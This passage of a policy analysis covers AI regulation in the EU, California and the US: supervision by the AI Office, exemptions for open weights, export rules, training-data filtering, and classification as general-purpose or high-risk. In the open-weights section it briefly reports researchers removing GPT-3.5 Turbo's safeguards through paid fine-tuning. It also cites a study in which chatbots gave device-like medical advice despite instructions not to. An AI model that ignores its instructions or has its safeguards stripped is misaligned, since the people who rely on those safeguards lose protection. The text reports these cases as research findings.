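The Omnibus also changed who enforces the rules for systems. National authorities normally do this, while the Commission enforces the rules for models. Under the original Act, the AI Office could supervise a system if the same provider had developed the model it runs on. The Omnibus made this power exclusive and extended it to companies within the same group, so that a developer can't avoid the AI Office by putting its applications into a subsidiary. The changes began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

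For these systems, the AI Office can demand documents, inspect business premises in the EU and order changes to the system. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a company cooperate. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months. The Omnibus leaves national authorities to supervise some systems, including AI in products that have their own safety law, in critical infrastructure and in the courts, as well as some systems from banks, police and border agencies. The AI Office also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model.

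This works well for a product such as Claude Security. The same officials can examine the model, the filters and the finished scanner, and Anthropic can't tell one regulator that a problem lies in the part another supervises. It also suits ChatGPT's router, since OpenAI developed both the models and the application.

The change has much less effect on agents that other companies build. Suppose Anthropic and a small software company each sell a recruiting tool based on Fable. From December 2027 both companies will have the same duties for high-risk systems, but the AI Office will supervise Anthropic's tool and a national authority will supervise the other. The AI Office is also not responsible for most businesses that use either tool, because it supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group.

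The rule for modified models can also affect which authority supervises a product. If Cursor became the provider of Composer 2 by retraining Kimi K2.5, the AI Office supervises the coding product that Cursor built on Composer 2. A national authority would supervise a rival's similar product if the rival used Kimi K2.5 without retraining it, even though the two products might carry the same risks.

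The Omnibus added no duties for agents either. If a coding agent is not high-risk, the AI Office can check that its provider avoids prohibited practices and meets the transparency rules, but it can't use the high-risk rules to demand human oversight or logs. The Act offers some help when the model and the application come from different companies. A national authority that can't get the information it needs about a model can request it through the AI Office, which must send what it considers relevant within 30 days. But the authority can do this only when investigating a high-risk system.

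## Open and closed weights

Most of the duties described so far apply to a model's provider regardless of how it releases the model. The EU AI Act makes an exception for some models whose weights anyone can download, and a US export rule of January 2025 contained a similar one.

Downloadable weights give legislators reasons for both lighter and stricter rules. People who have the weights can inspect the model, test it without the developer's permission, adapt it to a local language or a hospital's records, and keep using it if the developer goes out of business. But the developer can't monitor, repair or recall their copies. The developer of a closed model can read suspicious requests, suspend accounts, add a filter overnight or withdraw the model.

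### Degrees of openness

Developers can release a model in many ways between these two cases. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged them on a six-level scale, based on systems announced from 2018 to 2022. Solaiman wrote the paper at Hugging Face, which runs the best-known website for sharing models.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | See only what the developer chooses to show | Gopher, a language model from DeepMind |
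| Staged release | Use more of the system as time passes | GPT-2, which OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months in 2019 |
| Hosted access | Enter requests on the developer's own site or app | Midjourney, an image generator |
| API access | Connect their own software, and sometimes fine-tune the model | GPT-3 at its first release |
| Downloadable | Run, study and change the weights | OPT-175B, a language model from Meta |
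| Fully open | Also examine the training data and code | GPT-J, from the research collective EleutherAI |

More open releases are easier for outsiders to audit, but their misuse is harder to control. A developer can also gate access by vetting people before giving them an account or a download. It can close an account later, but Solaiman warns that gating a download is unreliable because recipients can pass the file on. Weights can also leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and they leaked twelve days later.

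Few models are fully open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none disclosed as much about its training data as the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, gives Nvidia's Nemotron as the prime example of a model between open-weight and fully open, since Nvidia has released much but not all of its training data. Someone who downloads an ordinary open-weight model can study how it behaves but often can't find out what data it was trained on.

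Licences can restrict a downloadable model too. In July 2025 Moonshot let anyone use Kimi K2 commercially, but required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. A year later its licence for Kimi K3 went further, as Willison (2026) pointed out. The licence requires a company that sells access to language models to get a separate agreement if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months. Interconnected, a newsletter on Chinese technology, observed that almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds that threshold.

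### The EU exemption

The EU AI Act's exemption covers only some of the duties on general-purpose models.

| Duty | Closed model | Qualifying open model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
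| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, securing the model | No | No | Yes |

To qualify, a provider must meet conditions on licensing, payment and disclosure, which the European Commission explains in its 2025 guidelines. The licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. It may require them to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms. It may also forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular users. A licence fails if it allows only research, forbids redistribution, or requires extra permission above a certain number of users or a separate commercial licence for certain uses. A model can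 still count as open source if the provider checks who is downloading it, as long as the checks don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

The provider may not charge for the model directly or indirectly. The Commission considers a provider to be charging if commercial users must pay, if the model won't work without a paid support contract, or if the provider offers the model only on its own website and charges for access or shows advertisements there. Collecting users' personal data also counts as charging, unless the provider uses the data solely to keep the model secure. The provider may sell optional services, including premium versions. Transactions between microenterprises don't count as charging.

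Finally, the provider must publish the weights, the model's architecture and information on how to use it, including its capabilities and limitations. The provider can keep the training data secret, so it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption is based on the idea that publishing the weights already makes a model transparent, so the provider can skip some of the documentation otherwise required for transparency.

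That reasoning doesn't apply to a model's dangers, and the exemption ends when a model enters the systemic-risk tier. Publishing the weights of a model that can help someone attack a power grid doesn't make the attack less likely. According to a recital of the Act, regulators also have a practical reason to learn about such models early, because measures to bring a model into compliance may be harder to carry out once the provider has released its weights. For instance, the Commission can order a provider to recall a model, but the order wouldn't erase copies on other people's computers.

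Moonshot's Kimi K2 could plausibly have met the conditions. Its licence required little more than a credit, and pretraining its 32 billion active parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. Kimi K3's clause on hosting companies is the kind of separate commercial licence that the Commission rules out, and the model is probably above the threshold too. Its successor K3.1 Pro, built on the same base, has about 104 billion active parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A model of that size reaches 10^25 FLOP after 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than K2 was trained on.

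### California and the export rule

SB 53 has no exemption for open models. It defines deploying a model as making it available to someone else to use, modify or copy, so a developer deploys a model by selling access to it or by publishing its weights. A large developer's safety framework must describe how it secures weights it hasn't released, but this requirement doesn't cover weights it has published.

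Treating both kinds of release alike also creates problems. A developer must report critical safety incidents, but it may never hear about an incident involving a copy on someone else's server. The transparency report is due only for a new or substantially modified model, so a company that sells access to a model and later publishes the same weights appears to have to file only one report, when it starts selling access, even though publishing the weights is the step it can't undo. Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably outside SB 53 anyway, since it would have needed about 160 trillion tokens of pretraining to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations.

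The US government took a different approach in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, mainly a rule about chips, also introduced export licences for the weights of the most advanced closed models, again with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted the weights of closed models less powerful than the best open model, because a foreign buyer could download something better. The department judged that, for the time being, the benefits of letting developers publish weights were greater than the risks.

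Under the rule, a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one laboratory abroad, but not to put them online for everyone. This makes sense if the purpose is to protect a technological lead, since publication leaves no secret to protect, but little sense if the purpose is to keep a dangerous model away from hostile users. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, so a Chinese company could have freed an American company's older model from export control by publishing a better open model. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it.

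### Customised closed models and hosted open ones

Both the EU exemption and the export rule assume that users can adapt models with open weights and that developers keep control of models with closed weights. But several developers of closed models let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples through a service, without giving them the weights. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used such a service to remove the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, with ten harmful examples and less than 20 cents in fees.

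Closed models can therefore be nearly as adaptable as open ones, but their developers can still screen the fine-tuning examples, test the customised model and delete it. A developer gives up some of this control if it installs its model on a customer's own servers, which the Commission lists as one way of placing a model on the market. A contract may still oblige the customer to keep logs or delete the model, but no contract can do this for weights that strangers have downloaded. Outside researchers also cannot study a closed model's weights, even if customers can fine-tune it. So the original reasons for distinguishing open from closed weights mostly hold.

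Hosted use of open models weakens the distinction more. OpenRouter passes requests on to models from many companies. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens there in August 2026 had open weights. That count excludes use by people who run models on their own machines, but the hardware needed makes this uncommon for the largest models. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up 1.4 terabytes. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running a model takes about 20% more memory than storing it, and gives a price of $32,000 for an Nvidia H200 chip with 141 gigabytes of memory. At those figures, K3.1 Pro needs twelve chips, which cost $384,000, not including the servers.

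Most people who use an open model will pay a company to host it rather than run it themselves. The host can log their requests and close their accounts, much as Anthropic or OpenAI can, so for an ordinary customer an open model may be no more private than a closed one. But the host didn't make the model, and the laws on models put few duties on hosts. Moonshot has some leverage over large hosts through its licence, which it could use to require monitoring as well as payment.

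Someone planning a serious crime can avoid monitoring by running an open-weight model on rented chips. At an illustrative price of $4 per chip per hour, twelve chips cost about $1,150 a day, and the rental company need not see any requests to the model. Solaiman and colleagues note more generally that a malicious user can run and adapt a model locally without anyone watching. The laws on catastrophic risk are mainly meant to stop such people, so the argument that nobody can monitor open weights still applies to the cases that matter most under those laws.

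### Delayed and withheld weights

Developers also release some models as closed and open them later. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model on 23 October 2026 for use in Moonshot's apps and through its API, and promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot released them that day, twelve days after the launch. It had done the same in July, when Kimi K3 was available only through Moonshot's own platform for eleven days. Maier (2026) remarked in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the label "open-weight" described an intention until the weights arrived.

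The EU guidelines grant the exemption only if the weights are public, so calling a model open isn't enough. The provider of a smaller model with a suitable licence would have to supply the full documentation while it sold exclusive access, but could be exempt from those duties once it published the weights. Anyone applying a rule that depends on the release method has to reclassify the model when that method changes.

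Delaying the release of the weights could be a useful safety measure, because the developer can watch how people misuse the hosted model while it can still decide to withhold them. Twelve days is a short time for this. Solaiman found that serious research on a system's effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years. The developer also has a commercial reason to wait, because it is the only seller until the weights are out.

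Some developers don't publish the weights of their best models. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most widely used open ones, launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 and kept it closed. Alibaba can monitor and withdraw the model, and outsiders can't inspect it, so the legal distinction between open and closed weights describes it correctly. But a rule that classified companies as open or closed developers wouldn't fit Alibaba, which now makes both kinds of model.

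### How far open models trail closed ones

The consequences of an irreversible release depend on what the model can do, and the best open models are now only a few months behind the best closed models available to the public. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a closed model first matched each open model's score on an index built to compare models over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because Moonshot had not released anything better. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

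Epoch AI, using its own capabilities index, found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months in 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private-test figure deserves some weight because developers can tune a model to public test questions.

A model's average score across many skills can be a poor guide to its hacking ability. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes jointly evaluated Kimi K3 in a simulated network attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, TechInformed reported. It also trailed by a wide margin on a separate test of exploits for the Chrome browser, according to The Decoder, but its safeguards did nothing to stop it from helping with attacks.

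K3 was then the strongest open model the institutes had tested for hacking, but open models have improved since. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October test in which GLM-5.3, another Chinese open model, received security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

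### Removing hazardous training data

A developer that can't monitor a model after release can try to make it less dangerous beforehand. Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro. According to Maier, the company noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the company expanded its later training. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both before the open release but kept ordinary coding tasks.

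Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
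| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Without the removal, later training raised the score 57.2 points above K3's. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The released model fails twice as often as the unfiltered one but is still far better than K3 at exploiting flaws. Most of the ability apparently came from training in ordinary programming, which Moonshot could hardly remove from a coding model.

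The scores also don't show how long the protection lasts. They describe the model as Moonshot released it, and anyone with the weights can put security tasks back into its training. Recovering the missing 9.5 points may take little training, because the model already has most of the skills involved.

The effects of filtering may last longer for knowledge that is easier to separate from everything else. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text on biology that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted relearning this knowledge through up to 300 million tokens of further training on such text. By the rule of thumb, that much retraining takes only about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, so a more determined effort might still succeed. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt,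 as a search tool would do. Filtering therefore makes open weights harder to misuse, but a regulator can't count on it as a permanent safeguard, especially against hacking.

### Irreversibility and marginal risk

One view is that a rule should ignore the release method and consider marginal risk, which is the risk with the release minus the risk without it. If a criminal can already get the same help from a search engine, a closed model or an older download, then publishing another set of weights adds little danger, and restricting it would sacrifice the benefits for little gain in safety. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used this test and recommended monitoring open weights instead of restricting them. Solaiman and colleagues similarly want regulators to consider the cost, skill and equipment people need to use a model, rather than whether it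 is labelled open or closed. A closed model with an easy interface can help more unskilled criminals than an open one that needs twelve expensive chips.

Moonshot defended its release in much the same terms. It said that open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But this comparison understates the marginal risk, because an attacker who uses a closed model has to get past its filters and may lose the account. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash is a better baseline because its weights are open too. By Moonshot's own scores, the unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have been better at hacking than V4.1-Flash, and the released version is slightly worse.

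The choice of baseline also causes problems over time, because if each developer compares its model with the best one already available for download, every release can look like a small step. K3.1 Pro adds almost nothing to V4.1-Flash on this test, yet together they raised the best open score from 33.3% to 85.7% in about three months. A regulator that approved each step separately would never have considered the total increase, so it would need a fixed limit in addition to this comparison.

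Those who want to keep the legal line can accept all of this and still argue that open weights are different, because a mistake about them is permanent. If testers discover a dangerous ability two months after release, the developer of a closed model can block it that day, while the developer of an open model can only warn people. Such discoveries are likely, because the same weights can do more as people write better scaffolds and pay for longer runs. A regulator can learn from a release-day test what the model can do with current software, but copies will still be in use when the software is better. Marginal risk partly answers this too, since an old model matters less once stronger ones are freely available, though that is little reassurance if the stronger ones are also dangerous.

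Defenders also benefit from open weights. A hospital can use a downloaded model to check old software without sending the code to anyone, and Moonshot argues that such code rarely gets a security review. Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on how quickly they patch their software, and the Firefox test shows that an open model can exploit a flaw before users receive the patch.

Irreversibility seems to matter more for models that could cause a catastrophe, and marginal risk for the rest. The EU exemption roughly follows this division, because it relieves providers of weaker open models from paperwork but not providers in the systemic-risk tier. Its weakness is that a compute threshold usually separates the two groups, so an open model trained efficiently with 8 × 10^24 FLOP can keep the exemption unless the Commission designates it as a systemic-risk model. The weakness of California's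 law is that it adds no requirements when a developer publishes weights. The state could require a separate risk assessment before publication, including tests of how easily someone could retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

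## Narrow and general-purpose AI

The EU AI Act separates narrow AI from general AI in two ways. A model is general-purpose if it can do many kinds of task well, however its developer describes it. An application's class depends on its intended purpose, which is the use its provider declares, so a company can change that purpose by rewriting the instructions and advertisements. Both ideas are hard to apply now that people ask the same assistant about recipes, blood test results and job applications.

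### The test of generality

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model refers to "significant generality" and a wide range of distinct tasks, but gives no way to count them. The European Commission decided in its 2025 guidelines that a list of tasks wasn't feasible. It looks instead at two things a developer can easily check. A model is presumptively general-purpose if

- its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP, and
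- it can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

The Commission gives language this role because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The criterion is only indicative. A model that meets it is not general-purpose if it does only a narrow set of tasks well, and an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose without meeting it. The guidelines' examples include these models, each trained with 10^24 FLOP.

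| What the model was trained for | Meets both parts of the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text, from a broad range of web text | Yes | Likely |
| Transcribing speech | Yes, since it generates text | No, if it does nothing else well |
| Generating songs from text prompts | Yes, since sung lyrics count as speech | No, if it does nothing else well |
| Playing chess or video games | No | No |
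| Modelling the weather | No | No |

The transcription example is easy to classify if the developer trained the model from scratch on recordings. But a developer can also fine-tune a general model to transcribe. The fine-tuned model may still be able to write essays and code, even if the product doesn't let users ask for them. Since the test concerns what the model can do, the developer would have to show that those other abilities are gone or no longer work well.

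### Why the line moved from 10^22 to 10^23

A recital of the EU AI Act treats models as general-purpose if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on "a large amount of data", but it doesn't define "large". The EU AI Office therefore proposed a compute threshold of 10^22 FLOP in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025). The office based this on four models with roughly a billion parameters, which had taken between 3 × 10^21 and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

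In July the Commission published a new list of eight models, trained with 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and raised the threshold tenfold. It explained that academic groups and non-profits had trained some of the earlier examples only for research, and that these were not typical of the models the Act should cover. The law firm Freshfields pointed out that fewer models than expected would now be presumed general-purpose.

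The two lists also reflect a change in engineering, because developers now train small models on far more text. One model on the April list had 1.1 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens. One on the July list had only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens. For a model with exactly a billion parameters, the rule of thumb gives

6 × 10^9 × (3 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP with the smaller dataset, and

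6 × 10^9 × (36 × 10^12) = 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP with the larger one.

The size in the recital is the same in both cases, but the compute differs by a factor of twelve. The cost varies even more. The cheapest model on the April list took 4,830 chip-hours, which would cost a little under $10,000 at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour. The most expensive on the July list took 370,000 hours on newer chips, which would cost $740,000 at the same rate. A run at the 10^23 threshold would cost about $112,000 on the newer chips if they ran at half their peak speed, as the Commission assumes.

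Many companies can afford to train a model using more than 10^23 FLOP. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch AI had already identified at least 201 models above that level when the guidelines came out, and another 126 that might be above it.

In April, the office suggested, as one example, that a model trained only on code could be narrow because coding was all it did well. The final guidelines count code as text and leave the example out. This seems right, since a coding agent can analyse data, run a business's software or attack a network, and these tasks count as coding only because the agent does them by writing programs.

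### Intended purpose in medicine

Medical device law relied on intended purpose long before AI laws existed. In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges this intent largely from the labelling, instructions and marketing rather than the underlying technology (Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance, *FDA CDS Guidance*, 2026). A language model sold for drafting emails is therefore not a medical device, although a product that uses the same weights to diagnose patients can be one.

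In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. To qualify, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, the software must not analyse medical images or certain signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines, and be meant to give recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for those recommendations instead of relying mainly on the software.

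Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether general chatbots avoid giving the kind of advice that would make purpose-built software a medical device. The FDA had not authorised any language model as a decision-support device. The researchers simulated a clinician consulting two popular models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3, in a range of situations. Both models readily gave such advice. They did so even when told not to, and most often in simulated emergencies, according to a University of Pennsylvania summary, Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*.

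The result for emergencies is not surprising. The FDA's guidance at the time treated specific instructions and time-critical advice as signs of a device, partly because a clinician in a hurry can't check the reasoning. A useful answer in an emergency is usually a specific instruction to act immediately, so helpful answers will tend to show these signs, whatever instructions the model has been given.

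The experiment measured what kind of advice the models gave, not whether the advice was good. It also didn't make either model a device, because legal status depends on what OpenAI and Meta intended. Weissman and colleagues concluded that regulation may be needed if health services formally deploy such models. Device rules are harder to apply to clinicians who use a general chatbot on their own initiative, and Penn LDI reports that a growing number do.

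The FDA has since relaxed its position, revising its guidance on decision support and on wellness products on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency's commissioner presented the changes as promoting AI innovation, although neither guidance document specifically mentions AI. The agency will now ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Some answers that counted as device-like in the experiment might therefore not expose a company to enforcement today.

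The 2016 exemption covers only recommendations to professionals, not to patients. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to device software meant for patients or caregivers. If its maker intends it to diagnose, a chatbot that tells a patient what illness they have is therefore more likely to be a device than one that tells the patient's doctor.

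OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can connect their medical records and fitness apps to it, and OpenAI states that it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that its intended use includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them to care, and that the FDA should step in. The FDA can consider the rest of a company's marketing despite a disclaimer, so the argument may succeed, but it would be much easier to make against a company that advertised diagnoses.

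A consumer can also combine products that attract little oversight into something close to a diagnostic service. Under the new wellness policy, the FDA will not focus on certain products that measure blood pressure or blood glucose. A consumer can give the readings from such a product to a general chatbot and ask for a diagnosis. EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots* reports that ECRI, a non-profit that studies health care safety, ranked the misuse of chatbots as the top health technology hazard of 2026. ECRI observed that the widely used chatbots are neither designed nor regulated for health care.

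European medical device law also starts from the manufacturer's stated purpose. An AI product that is a medical device and needs assessment by an outside body is also high-risk under the AI Act, and from August 2028 its provider must meet the Act's duties for high-risk systems. A company that declares a medical purpose has to support its claims with evidence, even if it built the product on someone else's general-purpose model. *Walking backward to ensure risk management of large language models in medicine* discusses how it can do so. A general assistant whose manufacturer makes no medical claims will usually avoid both sets of rules.

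### Specialised biological models

A narrow model can still be dangerous. The 2023 US executive order on AI accounted for this by setting a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

In February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order, the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released Evo 2. This model works much like a language model but predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence instead of the next piece of text. Researchers use it to estimate which mutations are harmful and to design new sequences. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which by the usual rule took

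6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Rule | What it covers | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Models above 10^23 operations, trained mainly on biological sequences | Would have been covered, at about 22 times the threshold |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Above 10^23 FLOP, generating language, or images or video from text | Probably not covered, since it generates DNA |
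| EU systemic-risk tier | General-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, or designated by the Commission | Not covered unless it is general-purpose |
| EU high-risk list | Uses in eight areas, such as employment, education and policing | Not covered; biological design is not among them |
| California's SB 53 | Foundation models above 10^26 operations | Not covered |

The third row matters most, because the Commission can designate models below the compute threshold only if they are general-purpose. If a specialised biological model became seriously dangerous, the Commission would have to argue that the model performs a wide range of distinct tasks before designating it, and the weather model example suggests this would be difficult.

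Generality depends on how many tasks a model can do, but one task may be enough to cause a catastrophe. A song generator and a genome model fall outside the rules under the Commission's test for much the same reason, although few people would consider them equally risky. The Arc Institute evidently saw a risk, because it left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. None of the laws in the table required this. The institute also published the weights, so someone else can train the model on the missing genomes, just as they can add back the hacking data that Moonshot removed.

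There is still a reasonable argument for putting general models first. A specialised model is of little use to someone who can't interpret its output or work in a laboratory, while a general model can explain things to a beginner. General models have also become good at practical biology. In the Virology Capabilities Test, which the research group SecureBio and its partners published in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on questions about laboratory problems, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. Anthropic's judgment that its Claude 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon also supports this argument.

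However, the argument is weaker than it was, because general models can now operate specialised ones. Biomni, a research agent from Stanford University, connects a language model to a large collection of biological software and databases, so that a scientist can describe a task in ordinary language. This is very useful for medicine, but it also means that the need for skill to run a specialised tool is less of a safeguard than it used to be. The EU would require the provider of a top-tier general model to assess the combined risk, but the maker of the specialised tool would have no matching duty to test it or to tell the provider what it can do.

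Restoring the American threshold would solve only part of the problem. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP can miss important biological models. Google DeepMind used a small fraction of that compute to train AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and contributed to a Nobel Prize. Many models above the threshold would also pose little danger. A sensible rule would have to consider what kind of sequences a model learned from and what it can design, which regulators can't determine from the number of operations.

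### A general assistant that ranks applicants

The EU AI Act's high-risk list consists of uses, such as selecting job applicants and assessing whether individuals can repay a loan. A general assistant such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot can help with either. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes a common reading of the Act in which the user decides what such an assistant is for. A user who chooses a high-risk purpose may then take on the provider's duties.

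The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, treat high-risk uses as part of an assistant's intended purpose if the company presents it as useful for almost everything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. The assistant is then high-risk, particularly if such uses are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service doesn't help if the advertisements show recruiters using the product. DLA Piper warns that companies may find consistent exclusion difficult, because many promote their assistants for recruitment and legal research.

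The draft also restates a rule from Article 25 of the Act. Someone who makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the provider's duties, but only if the system wasn't high-risk already. The vendor's marketing can therefore determine whether the vendor or the customer is responsible.

Suppose two small firms each give an assistant forty CVs and ask for a ranked shortlist. The first firm's vendor advertises its assistant for every kind of office work, so the vendor is the provider of a high-risk system and the firm is only a deployer, with lighter duties. The second firm's vendor has clearly excluded hiring in all its materials. The second firm has probably changed the assistant's purpose, so it must manage the risks, keep technical documentation and have the system assessed. It can't demand the vendor's documentation, because the vendor excluded this use. Few small firms could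 meet these duties, and many wouldn't know they had them.

This is only probable because the Commission has not settled when ordinary use amounts to changing a system's purpose. It is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. The draft guidelines on high-risk systems are not binding, and the public could comment on them until 23 July.

Under a strict reading, the draft could make most general assistants high-risk, even if no customer ever used them for hiring. The provider has to classify a system before putting it on the market, and the European Commission states that a high-risk classification doesn't require actual use. A vendor could avoid this classification by excluding hiring and credit in all its materials, but it would have to give up advertising to some valuable customers.

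The draft's examples also show how much depends on facts the vendor can't see. Ranking applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision. Organising the information in their CVs into a searchable database is exempt, because the Act exempts narrow procedural and preparatory tasks unless the system profiles people. A tool that helps an applicant tailor a CV to a vacancy is outside the list, since the applicant controls it and the employer never sees the advice. A recruiter and an applicant could send an assistant identical requests to compare a CV with a job advertisement, and only the recruiter's request would be for a high-risk use.

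Credit raises the same difficulty. The list covers assessing a person for a mortgage, but not assessing a person for a holiday loan or a company from its balance sheet. It also excludes software whose main purpose is to detect fraud, such as forged bank statements. A bank employee could do all of these tasks with one AI assistant. Dividing a mortgage decision among several agents wouldn't avoid the list if their combined work materially influenced the outcome, because the Commission would assess them together.

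### What a declared purpose still does

Defenders of intended purpose can reply that companies have to describe a product to sell it. To sell a diagnostic tool to hospitals, a company must claim that the tool diagnoses, and that claim brings it under the device rules. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* advises that intended use and marketing still drive a company's legal risk after the FDA's changes. If a company makes one claim to regulators and another to customers, the difference can become evidence against it in court.

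This is largely right about medical products that companies sell to hospitals and insurers. It is less convincing for a general assistant, which can attract millions of people with medical questions without advertising a medical use. Liability law partly fills this gap. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and takes its reasonably foreseeable use into account, so a disclaimer doesn't settle whether an assistant was defective. But a court hears the case after someone has been hurt, and that person still has to prove the defect and the damage. Medical device rules can require a company to test the product before anyone relies on it.

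The reply mostly fails in biology. The Arc Institute accurately describes Evo 2 as a research tool, so there is no misleading marketing to correct. It gives the model away, so it has no sales to lose. Damages after a catastrophe could far exceed what any non-profit could pay. Declaring a purpose protects people who rely on the description, such as a patient or a hospital, but it does very little to stop people who intend to ignore it, such as someone planning an attack.

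## Earlier cases: telephone networks and supercomputers

Engineering change had undone two technical categories in American law before AI laws existed. Telecommunications law separated carrying messages from processing them, and then companies began to sell both as one service. Export controls defined a supercomputer by its speed, but ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and buyers learned to link them.

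### Carrying messages and processing them

Telephone companies in the United States are common carriers under the Communications Act of 1934. They must charge reasonable rates, treat customers alike and let other carriers connect to their networks. When companies began to offer computing over telephone lines, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to decide whether these companies were common carriers too.

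The Federal Communications Commission tried to separate communications from data processing in three Computer Inquiries, which Cannon dates to 1966, 1976 and 1985. *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* (Cannon, 2003) explains that Computer I classified computers that ran the network as "pure communications" and computers at the ends of the lines, which people used directly, as "pure data processing". This division seemed to settle most questions, but *History of Computer Communications*, an online history, notes that "hybrid services" remained a problem.

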